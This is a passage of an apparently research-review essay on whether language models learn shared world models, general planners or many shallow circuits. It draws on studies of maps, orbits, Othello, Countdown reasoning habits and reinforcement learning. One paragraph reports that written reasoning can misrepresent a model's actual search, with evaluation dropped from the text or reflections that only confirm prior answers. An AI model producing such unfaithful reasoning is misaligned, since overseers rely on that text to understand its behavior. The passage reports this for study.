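The model trained on random walks was larger than the first model and saw more data. Size alone can't explain the difference in performance, because the second model was as large as the random-walk model and did worst. Random walks pass through places that no efficient route would visit, which forces a model to learn more of the map. Even so, when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations.

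They also gave seating puzzles to general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 on the equivalent of the same-corner test. These models are now old, and the puzzles test only one narrow kind of consistency.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a shared law instead of a shared map. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law of gravitation gives all these forces with a single short formula. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the transformer's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different nonsensical formulas.

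The test may account for part of this failure. The force depends on a planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could learn little about it from the positions it saw. This doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is easy to work out from the positions. Newton's law is about as short as useful shared knowledge can be, yet the network did not learn it even though its predictions were nearly perfect.

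When researchers trained networks that had learned the board game Othello to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Like MuZero's value-equivalent model, these networks seem to keep the distinctions that their training task rewards and blur the others. A general language model has many more tasks, so it should have to keep more distinctions. Larger models do share more of their features between languages. Anthropic found that the shared proportion in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model.

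### Large collections of shallow circuits

In March 2026, an essay on an online forum proposed that language models are capable without being much like optimizers. It described them as something like giant look-up tables whose entries are small circuits. In this account, the limited number of layers keeps each circuit shallow, and choosing which circuit to run must also be a shallow computation. The circuits share neurons, so a network can hold a very large number of them, and each produces text that other circuits can use. According to the essay, this description matches how models approach hard problems, by trying one strategy after another and seldom using the details of a failure to design a better attempt.

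If this is right, there may be no general planner to worry about, and safety training could correct or remove bad circuits one at a time. One commenter objected that shallow parts can together produce almost any behavior, as simple logic gates can be combined into any program. Checking each circuit would then reveal little about how they behave together. Another commenter compared the circuits to the crude mechanisms behind individual human thoughts, which together still produce careful reasoning.

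The essay also argued that a model can pass only about ten bits from one step to the next, because each step outputs a single token. Several people replied that attention also gives later positions access to the internal states of earlier ones. Gemma's rhymes are a small example, since the second line depends on activations stored at the line break and not on any word written there.

One reply suggested why training might produce such circuits. Evolution selects mutations by their effects over an animal's whole lifetime, so every use of a general-purpose ability counts in its favor. Gradient descent instead adjusts weights according to what would have helped on particular examples, which may favor local fixes. The commenter presented this as a rough idea, and it is hard to test directly.

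The piecemeal planning in Qwen-3 and the five laws of gravity fit the essay's account well. The shared directions in Claude also fit to some extent, because circuits need a common format to use one another's results. The account is least convincing for written reasoning, because a shallow procedure is no longer shallow when it can run again on its own output. The essay explicitly leaves this case unresolved.

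### Search on the page

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four habits in models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. The study used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

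A model that proposes a combination, works out its value, compares it with the target of 32 and tries another is a planner by the definition used here. It represents an objective, which anyone can change by editing the prompt.

Gandhi and colleagues gave two models of about three billion parameters the same reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B reached 30 percent. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked before the training, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits, reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the habits. Examples padded with meaningless text did not help, so the benefit came from what the model wrote and not from having more tokens to compute with.

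The habits also appear outside Countdown. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) examines 480 answers to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and reports behaviors such as backtracking in every answer. Both studies used a language model to label the habits. Similar wording in two subjects doesn't prove that the same internal mechanism produced it.

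The text can also be a misleading record of the search. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one combination after another, so its evaluation no longer appeared in the text. Models can also write out evaluation that does little to guide the search. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which models' reflections mostly confirmed the answer they already had.

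### Whether reinforcement learning creates the procedure

Much of the research that Hu and colleagues review suggests that reinforcement learning selects procedures a model already has, mostly teaching it when to use them. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a base model, which has not had this training, solves as many problems as the reasoning model made from it when the base model gets enough attempts at each. Other researchers found directions in base models' activations that control backtracking.

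However, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, models could produce solutions that their base models never produced. Experiments on artificial tasks may reconcile the two results. When models first learned the basic skills separately, reinforcement learning taught them to combine those skills in new ways. Models that first learned from complete solutions generalized much worse after reinforcement learning. A model may therefore need to have the individual skills before reinforcement learning can teach it new ways to combine them.

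There is less evidence about transfer between subjects. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the four habits, and it then improved at Countdown as much as Qwen did. The habits carried over from general mathematics to a number game, but these are closely related. Hu and colleagues also describe work in which training on worked solutions to imitate them lowered performance on unfamiliar problems, and later reinforcement learning recovered only some of the loss.

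Two other findings in the survey count against a uniform search procedure, at least in models from 2025. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote more as puzzles became harder, up to a point, and then wrote less, even though they were far from their length limit. Palod and colleagues found that the length of the reasoning often depended more on how closely a problem resembled the training data than on how much computation it needed. A general search routine should take longer on harder problems, whether or not they look familiar.

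### How much of the search is shared

The part of the search procedure that different subjects share could be quite small. Deciding to abandon an attempt and try another is much the same in algebra and programming, but proposing a good next attempt takes knowledge of the subject, and so does recognizing that the last one failed. If the shared part is small, nearly all the stored bits would encode knowledge of the subjects, just as nearly all of them encode the map in the large maze.

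The damage test suggested for two board games would also work here. Researchers could suppress the direction that controls backtracking in mathematics and check whether the model also gets worse at programming and planning a journey.

Compression could explain some of the sharing. A model that has to predict millions of worked solutions can save capacity by learning once that a failed attempt often leads to another, rather than separately for each subject. However, Qwen and Llama had about the same number of parameters, and only Qwen had the habit of trying again after a failed attempt. Gandhi and colleagues were able to give Llama this habit by changing its training text, which suggests that the main difference between the models was their training text.

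Reward then determines which habits a model keeps. When Llama started with all four, reinforcement learning on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Checking and backtracking suit a game in which a player can try many combinations with little effort. Qwen's answers also became much longer as it improved, so training favored more search even though it increased running time.

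One result in Hu and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of the number of bits involved. Ward and colleagues (2025) induced reasoning in a base model with a rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest possible adjustment to a layer's weights. The adapter relied on abilities the base model already had, so its size doesn't measure the size of the planner. But the result shows that a network that already has extensive knowledge can need very few additional parameters to start searching in the text it writes.
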